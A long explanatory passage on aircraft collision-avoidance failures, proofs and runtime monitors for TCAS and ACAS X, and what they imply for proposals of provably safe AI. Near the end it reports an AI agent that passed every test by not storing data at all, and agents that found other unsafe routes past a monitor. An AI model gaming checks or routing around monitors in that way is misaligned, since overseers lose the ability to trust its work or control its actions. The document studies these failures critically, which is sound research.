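Some caution about reversals is reasonable, because when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, a small measurement error can make the lower one appear higher. According to the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009), the reversal logic was based on assumptions and engineering judgment that engineers later had to re-evaluate in light of experience. The restriction on reversals was part of the specification, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have revealed the flaw. To find the flaw, engineers would have had to test the logic against an additional requirement that TCAS protect a crew even when the other crew disobeys its instructions.

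According to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), engineers already knew about the problem and had developed a change to the reversal logic in 2000, two years before the collision. A later analysis found eight other European cases in five years, and FlightGlobal quotes its conclusion that in each one "collision was only avoided by chance".

Version 7.1 made two main changes:

- It monitors whether aircraft comply with their advisories and can reverse an advisory even when they are within 100 ft of each other vertically, as the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported.
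- It replaces the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old advisory always called for a lower vertical speed, but some pilots misunderstood it and made the conflict worse.

The European Union required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on older ones by 1 December 2015, according to *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation IFALPA. The deadline for older aircraft came 15 years after engineers first developed the change.

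### The Potomac collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport in Washington. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter was following a published route down the Potomac, close to the jet's approach path. The two aircraft collided at about 278 ft, killing all 67 people on board.

The NTSB listed airspace design first among the causes. The FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach, had not regularly reviewed it, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. Air traffic control also relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep effective visual separation, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. The NTSB listed the limits of the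 alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor.

There had been plenty of warning. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 showed 348 encounters in which a helicopter on this route or the one leading into it came within 500 ft of an airplane.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was 6.5 nautical miles away. It was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The instructor pilot reported seeing the jet and asked to maintain visual separation, but had probably identified the wrong airplane. Poor reception had cut the word "circling" from the controller's message, so the crew did not learn that the jet was heading for a different runway from the others. Later, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of an instruction to pass behind the jet.

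The jet was at a height of 448 ft when its TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later, at its rate of descent, the jet would have been below 400 ft, where TCAS no longer gives this alert aloud. The alert did not include the helicopter's position, and the airline had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. Both pilots were busy with the final turn, and the helicopter's lights were hard to tell apart from the city's. The pilots pulled up about one second before impact.

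TCAS never gave an advisory because it suppresses all advisories below 900 ft when an aircraft is descending, and below 1,100 ft when it is climbing. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had operated as designed but was ineffective, partly because of these limits.

If TCAS had ordered a climb 15 seconds before the collision, the jet would have been about 260 ft higher when it reached the helicopter. This rough calculation assumes that the jet followed the standard five-second delay and climb, that it could climb normally during its final turn, and that the helicopter's path was unchanged.

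### Why advisories stop near the ground

An aircraft that descends near the ground to avoid another aircraft could hit the ground instead, so TCAS limits descent advisories more strictly than others. It does not order an increased descent below about 1,450 ft or any descent below about 1,100 ft. The risk of hitting the ground does not explain why TCAS also suppresses climb advisories.

The NTSB traces the general limit to unwanted alerts. When engineers designed TCAS, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce these alerts, but nobody lowered the limits.

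TCAS still gives other unwanted alerts because it does not take into account that pilots who can see each other may safely fly closer together than usual. Even with the existing limits, airliners received about 15 advisories a month within ten nautical miles of Reagan National. Lower limits could cause crews to abandon more landings because of helicopters that posed no danger.

The ACAS X theorem of Jeannin and colleagues leaves out such altitude limits. It accepts "no advisory" when a safe advisory could still follow, but the real system would not issue that later advisory to an aircraft descending through 450 ft. Adding the altitude limit to the theorem's starting conditions would make it fit the real system better, but the theorem would then not cover flight 5342.

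### An altimeter within tolerance

The helicopter's route had a ceiling of 200 ft where the collision happened, but the helicopter was at 278 ft. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 ft too low, so the crew believed they were below the ceiling.

This could happen even with working altimeters. A barometric altimeter measures air pressure, which is disturbed by airflow from the main rotor and around the helicopter's external fuel tanks. The resulting error adds to the instrument's own permitted error, and the total can exceed 100 ft. Maintenance checks would not reveal the airflow error because mechanics perform them with the rotor stopped. Army standards also allow a pilot to stray 100 ft from the intended altitude. An instrument error and a pilot error of 100 ft each, both within tolerance, can add up to 200 ft, which is the height of the ceiling.

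The NTSB analysed 523 helicopter flights on this part of the route, and 260 had exceeded the ceiling at some point. Neither the FAA nor the Army had recognised that the ceiling was incompatible with normal altimeter errors. Each altimeter could meet its requirement, but nobody had checked that helicopters would stay clear of landing airplanes when the errors combined.

The instructor pilot's altimeter also supplied the altitude that the transponder sent out, in steps of 100 ft. The jet's TCAS therefore probably received too low an altitude for the helicopter and would have overestimated the vertical gap between the aircraft.

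A broken solder connection made the helicopter's transponder transmit the wrong aircraft address, and incorrect settings kept it from broadcasting its position by ADS-B. Seven other helicopters in the same battalion had also stopped broadcasting their positions. But the NTSB found that neither fault contributed to the collision. The transponder still answered interrogations, so radar and the jet's TCAS could track the helicopter, and the jet had no equipment to receive ADS-B.

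### What a newer system would have done

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment. It ran each case at least 100 times with varying sensor errors and counted NMACs. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts but followed every advisory after the usual delay of five or three seconds.

| Equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, existing limits | traffic alert about 8 seconds earlier, but no advisory |
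| TCAS II on the jet, advisories down to 300 ft | NMAC risk falls by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, advisories down to 300 ft | NMAC risk falls by more than 90% |
| Draft ACAS Xr on the helicopter, existing TCAS II limits on the jet | NMAC risk falls by more than 50% |

Replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa would not have produced an advisory, because ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits. ACAS Xr stops giving advisories below 200 ft, close to where the helicopter was flying, and would have helped more often without that limit.

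The percentages apply only to this encounter and do not measure how many unwanted alerts the lower limits would cause elsewhere. They also assume that every pilot obeys advisories, but the Tupolev's crew did not. The jet's crew would probably have obeyed, because the airline had trained its pilots to follow an advisory even against a controller's instructions.

The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa can safely give traffic alerts and advisories at lower altitudes (A-26-34) and, if it can, to require aircraft to adopt the lower limits (A-26-35). It also recommended requirements to carry ACAS X (A-26-32 and A-26-33) and ACAS Xr (A-26-36).

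### What the FAA and Congress have done

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. In March 2025, it removed the section of the helicopter route where the collision happened and prohibited the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. The NTSB judged that these changes went further than its urgent recommendation. In January 2026, the FAA reported more changes to the helicopter routes around the airport.

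Congress has focused mainly on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilot. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then had to reconcile it with the House's ALERT Act. Congressional leaders announced a compromise on 7 December 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Aircraft that must already broadcast by ADS-B would also need ADS-B In by 31 December 2031, and the FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide.

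The compromise also narrows the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify. The Black Hawk was on an annual evaluation flight for one of its pilots.

In the NTSB's simulation, an ADS-B In display would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did, and shown them where to look. It would have worked even though the helicopter was not broadcasting, because ground stations relay radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In. But the display does not give manoeuvring instructions, so the pilots would still have had to find the helicopter among the city lights.

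The compromise does less about advisories near the ground. The House bill provided for a rule moving the TCAS fleet to ACAS Xa. As Walsh describes it, the compromise instead calls for an FAA plan to advance ACAS X, including better protection at low altitudes. When the leaders announced the final text, both chambers still had to vote on it.

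## Can runtime checks and other designs keep a proof true in flight?

Runtime checks can detect when an encounter no longer meets a proof's assumptions and switch to a fallback. The fallback restores the guarantee only if the encounter is still close enough to the model and there is time to act. Designers can also prove in advance that a network obeys a safety rule, or store corrections for its known errors, but the result is only as good as the rule or table it is based on.

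### Turning a proof into a test

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a test from a proved model of a machine, which a computer can run while the machine operates. In its water tank example, a controller measures the water level x at least every ε seconds and then sets the flow f, and the level must never exceed m. The proved model allows an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε, because the tank then cannot overflow before the next measurement. If a 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and the controller runs every four seconds, the limit is half a litre per second.

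The obvious test is whether the level is below m, but that test fails only once the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex derives three earlier ones:

- A *controller monitor* checks whether the model allows the controller's decision. If not, a proven fallback action replaces it.
- A *model monitor* compares each measurement with the previous one. Half a litre per second for four seconds should add two litres, so if the tank has gained three, the model is wrong about something.
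- A *prediction monitor* checks whether the decision would still be safe if the real flow differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X does the difficult reasoning beforehand, so the machine only has to put measured numbers into a formula. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program in *VeriPhy* and tested the result on robots. It remains uncertain whether the physical world matches the model, and the monitors check this during operation. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adapts the approach to machines whose sensors measure only part of their state.

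For ACAS X, the controller monitor would amount to the safe-region test, and the model monitor would check that the intruder flies straight and the pilot complies. In the head-on encounter at 15,000 ft, the intruder started descending just as the ownship received "descend", and the aircraft passed about 75 ft apart. If the intruder reports its altitude in 100 ft steps, its reported altitude might not change for 5.6 seconds. If the system then orders a climb and the pilot begins accelerating upward at g/3 three seconds later, the ownship would pass about 1,000 ft above the intruder, provided the intruder keeps descending. ACAS X might well reverse its advice without a monitor, but the monitor would also show that the theorem no longer applied.

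Mitsch and Platzer guarantee the fallback only if the real system stays within a known distance of the model. Otherwise, the fallback is a best effort. If an intruder unexpectedly turns towards the ownship two seconds before they meet, there may be no safe action left. A monitor also depends on the sensors, so a constant altimeter error could pass every check.

### Three places for the safe regions

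Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways to build their safe regions into ACAS X:

| Where the safe regions would act | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In the optimisation that produces the score table, as a large penalty on unsafe advisories | feeds directly into the original design | how large to make the penalty |
| After the table, as a check that replaces an unsafe advisory | strong guarantee while the model's assumptions hold | needs a new decision component |
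| Among the online adjustments, as an extra penalty | ACAS X already has the mechanism | how large to make the penalty, and how it would interact with the others |

Penalizing an unsafe advisory is weaker than replacing it, because other penalties can outweigh that one. If an unsafe advisory loses 50 points but the only safe one loses 60 from another adjustment, the system may still select the unsafe advisory.

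With the original safe regions, replacing the table's advisories would also give pilots stronger advice earlier than they needed it, because the test would override the table even where a later advisory could have corrected the problem. The safeable version of the test would avoid most of these overrides.

The available evidence suggests, but does not confirm, that the final standard uses none of the three. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were still discussing them with the development team. In May 2016, some of the same researchers tried the third on run 14 of ACAS X. Their 2019 paper, published after the first complete ACAS Xa standard, still describes the approach as needing more development and evaluation.

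### Waiting until the last safe moment

*Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks* (Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that avoids intervening in ACAS X for as long as possible. Once a second, the controller checks whether at least one of its seven plans would still prevent an NMAC if the pilot manoeuvred unhelpfully for one more second and then took five seconds to respond. If so, it does nothing. Otherwise, it starts a safe plan immediately, unless the advice from ACAS X already fits one. Each plan consists of one or two advisories and leads to the strongest available climb or descent.

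In the earlier example with a closing speed of 800 ft/s, a pilot who flies level for five seconds before climbing needs a starting distance of at least 8,940 ft. If the controller runs at 9,700 ft and next at 8,900 ft, it must order the climb at 9,700 ft, because 8,900 ft is too close. The real controller allows for worse pilots, so it would act earlier.

If the intruder first appears at 8,000 ft, the same climb guarantees only about 70 ft of vertical separation by the time the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. That is less than the 100 ft needed to prevent an NMAC, but much better than a collision. In such cases, the controller calculates the worst-case vertical separation for each plan and chooses the plan that maximizes it. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved this calculation correct in the theorem prover Coq and generated the program from the proof.

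They tested the controller on encounters in which run 14 could lead a compliant pilot into an NMAC even though safe advice existed. When the sensor noise stayed within the proof's assumptions, the controller prevented every NMAC. They then configured the controller for perfect tracking but gave it the noisy tracks that ACAS X used. In 12,109 encounters, ACAS X alone had an NMAC rate of about 90%. Adding the controller as an online adjustment reduced the rate to about 45%, and using the controller alone reduced it further. The controller did not make reversals more frequent.

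The noise came largely from converting the direct distance between the aircraft into a horizontal distance. If an intruder is 1,000 ft higher and 100 ft away horizontally, the direct distance is 1,005 ft. Overestimating it by 50 ft makes the horizontal distance appear to be about 336 ft. The separation that the controller guarantees is calculated from such estimates, so it can be wrong too. The ACAS X team made the tracking more stable in response to these findings.

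Across 500,000 encounters in ordinary simulated traffic, the controller reduced the probability of an NMAC only from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000, or by 3.6%. If the two runs were independent, the difference is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it. The controller halved the NMACs in the dangerous encounters, but a developer who looked only at the average for ordinary traffic would hardly notice.

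### Proving that a network obeys the rule

A runtime check replaces a bad decision after the controller has made it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, try to prove before any flight that a network never makes one. They start with a proved model, such as the one for ACAS X, and use ModelPlex to derive its controller monitor. Instead of running the monitor in flight, they give it to a neural network verifier as a property to prove. For ACAS X, the property is roughly this:

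if the current advisory is safe, the network either keeps it or chooses another safe one

If this holds for every possible input, each decision leaves the aircraft safe for the next one, so an encounter that starts safe stays safe indefinitely. The verifier can establish this closed-loop guarantee with an open-loop check of only the network's inputs and outputs, because the original theorem already covers the aircraft's motion.

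Like Julian and colleagues, Teuber and colleagues first replace the curved boundaries of the safe regions with straight ones, which can produce false counterexamples. They check every apparent counterexample against the exact formula. This is feasible because the exact check involves only the few inputs, rather than hundreds of neurons, as long as no neuron switches on or off. They also group the cases so the verifier does not analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For collision avoidance, this left about 19,000 queries, compared with the 39 trillion that a simple expansion could have produced.

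They applied the method to the VCAS networks, for intruders in level flight between 6 and 40 seconds away:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
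| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is following "climb at 1,500 ft/min" when the network switches the advice to a descent, causing a near mid-air collision (NMAC) six seconds later. The counterexample regions differ in size, so their number is not a failure rate, but they show engineers everywhere the network needs retraining or a fallback.

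The two "safe" results are narrow. Teuber and colleagues did not check "clear of conflict", so a network that wrongly gave no alert would still pass. Julian and colleagues had found this to be the most common fault. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders also found counterexamples for both networks that had passed.

The six "unsafe" results do not necessarily contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VCAS is safe when the intruder flies level and the pilot responds perfectly. That proof covers only the situations that can arise as an encounter develops, and it lets later advisories correct earlier ones. The newer study's property covers every situation in the given range and requires each advisory to be safe forever.

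### Storing the network's mistakes

A *Safety Net* combines a network with a table of the inputs for which its advice is wrong. The system looks in the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed this for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the possible situations into boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the score table throughout each box. If the tools could not confirm this, the box went into the Safety Net's table.

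According to Christensen and colleagues, that study covered one pair of speeds and 304,000 boxes. The networks matched the table in about 95% of cases and took up at least 122 MB, while the stored corrections took up at most 162 kB.

Christensen and colleagues built complete Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS in 2026. They trained the networks on every grid point, tested them on the same points and stored every error. Testing on the training data is acceptable here, though it normally isn't, because the network only has to reproduce a finite table.

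| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both would fit in a current flight management computer, and both produce an answer in under 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the 4 GiB ACAS X table, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems than ACAS X.

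The last row of the table is a fairer comparison because these Safety Nets give advice only for grid points and so do not need the scores. A plain list with one byte per grid point would give the same advice in less memory. A more compact format for the corrections would cut the VCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB. Compression could matter more for the full ACAS Xu, but Christensen and colleagues expect a Safety Net on that scale to be considerably larger than theirs.

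### What "100% correct" means

Christensen and colleagues describe the output as 100% correct across the discretised operating range. That guarantee holds at the grid points. When the aircraft are between grid points, the system uses the nearest one, whereas the original table would interpolate. The HCAS grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, so the nearest grid point can be 4.5 degrees off. For an intruder 40,000 ft away, that is a sideways error of about 3,100 ft.

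Bak and Tran's proofs apply to a controller that rounds its inputs. A Safety Net also rounds its inputs, so researchers could use the same method to look for collisions in closed loop. Christensen and colleagues report no such analysis.

"Correct" also means only that the advice agrees with the table. If engineers built a Safety Net for run 13 of ACAS X, "correct" advice would include the table's unsafe "do not climb" entry for an ownship that would otherwise climb safely past a descending intruder.

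- If the network also advises "do not climb", it agrees with the table and counts as correct. The pilot levels off and the aircraft pass about 66 ft apart.
- If the network advises "maintain climb", the ownship would pass about 1,000 ft above the intruder. But this differs from the table, so the engineers record it as an error and store "do not climb" as the correction.

In the second case, the Safety Net replaces safe advice with unsafe advice, and agreement with the table rises to 100%. A safe-region check on the final output would catch this, because "do not climb" fails the check here and another advisory passes. The two methods protect against different errors, and a system could use both.

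### European guidance on machine learning

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that extends the usual development process with separate steps for training a model and verifying what it has learned. Developers must set a limit on how much worse the model may perform on situations outside its training data. They must also verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft against their requirements.

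EASA accepts that statistical limits of the first kind are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net avoids this problem because developers can compare it with the table at every grid point, leaving no unseen points. This is their reading of the guidance, not an EASA ruling. The guidance also asks for stable behaviour across the whole operating range, including the space between grid points, and they leave the extension to that space for future work.

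A proposed new version, released for consultation in June 2026, covers AI more generally and splits the requirement on unseen data into an advance estimate and a later check. A Safety Net helps with the check, but the estimate still has the old problem.

Christensen and colleagues also report that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional aviation certification only up to Level C, and only for a few applications such as recognising runway signs. The FAA requires the stricter Level B for the most critical ACAS Xa software.

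### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested another kind of runtime protection on a modified F-16 with a human pilot (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). This protection uses a *control barrier function*, which is positive while the aircraft is safely inside its limits and zero at the boundary. The controller must keep the function from becoming negative.

The system continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, here a level 180-degree turn. It takes the smallest safety margin m along the predicted path and blends two commands:

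command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βm)

The constant β sets how late and how sharply the system intervenes. If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, half at a margin of 0.7 and all of it at zero. The backup therefore takes over from the pilot gradually and gives control back when the pilot turns away from the limit.

In September 2024, the team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. The pilot tried to break through an altitude floor, a ceiling and a *geofence* (the boundary of a forbidden area), and the system kept the aircraft from crossing any of them. It also had to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went outside this range by fractions of a g.

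Singletary and colleagues trace the overshoot to a simplification in their model, which assumed that the load approaches the commanded value smoothly and never exceeds it. Under that assumption, capping the command at 4 g guarantees that the load stays at or below 4 g, so they capped only the command. The F-16's real controls respond in a more complicated way. The team suggests leaving a margin below the limit, or modelling the controls in more detail and limiting the load itself.

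Their flight model also treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. Singletary and colleagues justify such simplifications by citing theory and experiments in which controllers based on simple models kept drones and walking robots safe. They say this evidence provides practical assurance for the F-16. The aircraft also bobbed gently up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth. Stronger intervention would have reduced this, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control.

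The system did not have to avoid other aircraft, a task the team leaves to future work. Avoiding them would require an evasive backup manoeuvre and a safety margin based on the distance to the intruder. Unlike a geofence, an intruder can move, so the prediction would also need a limit on how it might manoeuvre.

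## What follows for claims of provably safe AI?

Some researchers propose that developers should deploy powerful AI only with a mathematical proof that it is safe. The aviation record supports this idea for narrow parts of an AI system with clear requirements. It gives much less support for relying on proofs about what a general AI system will do in the world. This is because aviation proofs have been weakest in their requirements and their models of the world, and both are harder to get right for general AI.

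### The case for proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest case for provably safe AI. Its argument rests on proofs being easy to check, even when they are very hard to find. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. However intelligent an AI system becomes, it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets its requirements, and they would need to understand only the requirements and the checker.

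Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into hardware. Chips would run only programs that carry such proofs, and DNA synthesis machines would work only after checking a proof of safety. If terrorists tried to use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone, the hardware could stop them at every stage because they lacked the required proofs. Most deployed programs would be conventional code, which is easier to verify than neural networks. AI tools would produce this code by translating useful methods that neural networks had discovered.

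"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that safety can be guaranteed only by mathematical proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable hostile AI may find that way. This is a good argument about a computer on its own. For a computer that acts in the world, a missing proof shows only that a violation could happen in some world that fits the stated assumptions, and that world may not be the real one. For instance, most of the ACAS X advisories that failed the strict safety test passed once the analysis allowed for later corrections.

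Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make a more flexible proposal. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, is one of them. Their approach has three components, all of which already have counterparts in the 2015 ACAS X proof:

| Component | Purpose | Counterpart in the ACAS X proof |
|---|---|---|
| World model | describes how the system's outputs affect the world | equations of motion, an intruder that flies straight, limits on the pilot's response |
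| Safety specification | states which effects are acceptable | no NMAC |
| Verifier | shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | the theorem prover KeYmaera |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of the world model, specification and verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The ACAS X proof would reach level 9 of 10 for its verifier, but only level 3 of 7 for its specification, a hand-written rule about one limited property. They expect hand-built world models, such as those for aircraft controllers, to reach level 4 or 5 of 5. But level 4 requires a model that provably allows for everything physics allows, and the model in the ACAS X proof leaves out the turns that real intruders make.

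The guarantee can also be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for an hour is 99.64%, which leaves up to a 0.36% chance of failure.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the aviation limit for safety-critical functions such as flight control as one failure in a billion hours. To guarantee that with the formula, ε would have to be below about one in 3.6 trillion. Nobody could confirm this by watching the system, since 3.6 trillion seconds is about 114,000 years. Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining independent components. This helps less with a world model, because two controllers verified against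 the same wrong model can fail together.

### Where the UK programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on such ideas through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. The programme also aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

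By May 2026, the plan had changed. Ammann explains in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools, and it now focuses first on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also cancelled a planned second funding round for applications in which software controls physical equipment, although existing projects of that kind continue. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

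This change moves the programme towards problems where proofs have worked well. Ammann cites an earlier US programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is impressive evidence about software security, but not about whether the helicopter would avoid other aircraft.

### The critics and the replies

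Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but it proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

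Proofs about biology are harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require a precise simulation of the human body. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Proving the virus harmless would also require measuring the body's starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

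Dalrymple and colleagues propose both a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens and an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below some limit. Dickson's objection is strong against the second proposal but weak against the first, which could work from a list of pathogens, though a list would not protect against a virus that is not on it. A reader's reply to Dickson's essay calls the objection a straw man because the actual proposals address narrower questions about DNA, but that is true only of the first. Dickson also presents supporters as promising a failure rate of zero, which is a fairer description of Tegmark and Omohundro than of Dalrymple and colleagues.

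Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. The aviation record supports this. NASA researchers found errors in the published ADS-B limits because attempting a proof required them to state the limits precisely.

They also argue that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a system needs only one plan that works and can adjust it when something unexpected happens, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might set in motion.

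Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, make a related criticism of software written by AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). They distinguish three gaps:

- The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down.
- The *model gap* is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one.
- The *evaluation gap* appears when a check accepts a program that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

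A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but leaves the other two open. In one example, an agent tasked with speeding up a program that stores data made it six times faster by not storing the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new program regenerated them when asked. It passed every correctness test, and a formal proof based on the same requirements and test data could have succeeded too.

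Krentsel and colleagues accept that all the gaps can close in a small enough problem. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and it must output the correct sum, starting again from zero after 255. A proof can completely establish that it does, although the adder's timing, power use and resistance to heat would each need a separate requirement and model.

Other critics argue that verification is impossible in principle. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviours above a certain complexity, defined as the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the behaviour. But the theorem shows only that a verifier cannot prove a single statement asserting both that a behaviour is safe and that its complexity exceeds a high threshold. The statement is unprovable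 because of the claim about complexity, and safety alone may be easy to prove. For example, if the only safety rule is that a message must begin with a zero, a verifier can check any message, however complex the rest of it is.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* addresses a similar argument from computability theory. It notes that the popular reading of that argument would also undermine the well-established field of formal verification. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but developers need a proof only for the program they intend to use.

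### The requirement

Aviation is very good at making software meet its requirements, but has had more trouble getting the requirements right. Levy and Perl report no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft that investigators attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Yet TCAS II worked as specified in two fatal collisions, even though collision avoidance has an unusually clear requirement, because an NMAC has exact dimensions.

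*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, uses the standard engineering distinction between verification and validation. Verification, which includes proof, means checking whether developers built the system correctly, while validation means checking whether they built the right system.

Validation is much harder for general AI. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on who follows it and what happens afterwards, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the measure may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it.

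Translating a requirement into formal language is another source of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies relevant to agents built on large language models. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, although such translations usually follow the formal language's grammar. A verifier given a wrong translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong requirement. Newer models may translate better, but someone who knows the intended requirement still has to check the result.

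The survey also covers attempts to enforce requirements while an agent works. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, checks on single pieces of advice from the ACAS Xu prototype networks missed collisions that developed over a whole encounter. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies, so the exact percentages may change a lot.

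Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a narrower requirement. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. This requirement is almost as precise as the definition of an NMAC, and meeting it would be valuable, but it wouldn't prevent harm by somebody who has stolen the credentials.

### The model of the world

Most of the proofs assume that the intruder flies straight, even though seven numbers describe an encounter for the ACAS Xu prototype networks and the physics of flight is well understood.

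People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of actions a person might take and proving that the system is safe for all of them. The ACAS X proofs do this for pilots, but the alerts then have to come much earlier.

The aircraft limits what a pilot can do in five seconds, but nothing comparable limits what a person might do with an AI system's advice over the following year. A proof that covers too few possible actions leaves out things that people really do, while a proof that covers them all will allow hardly any useful advice.

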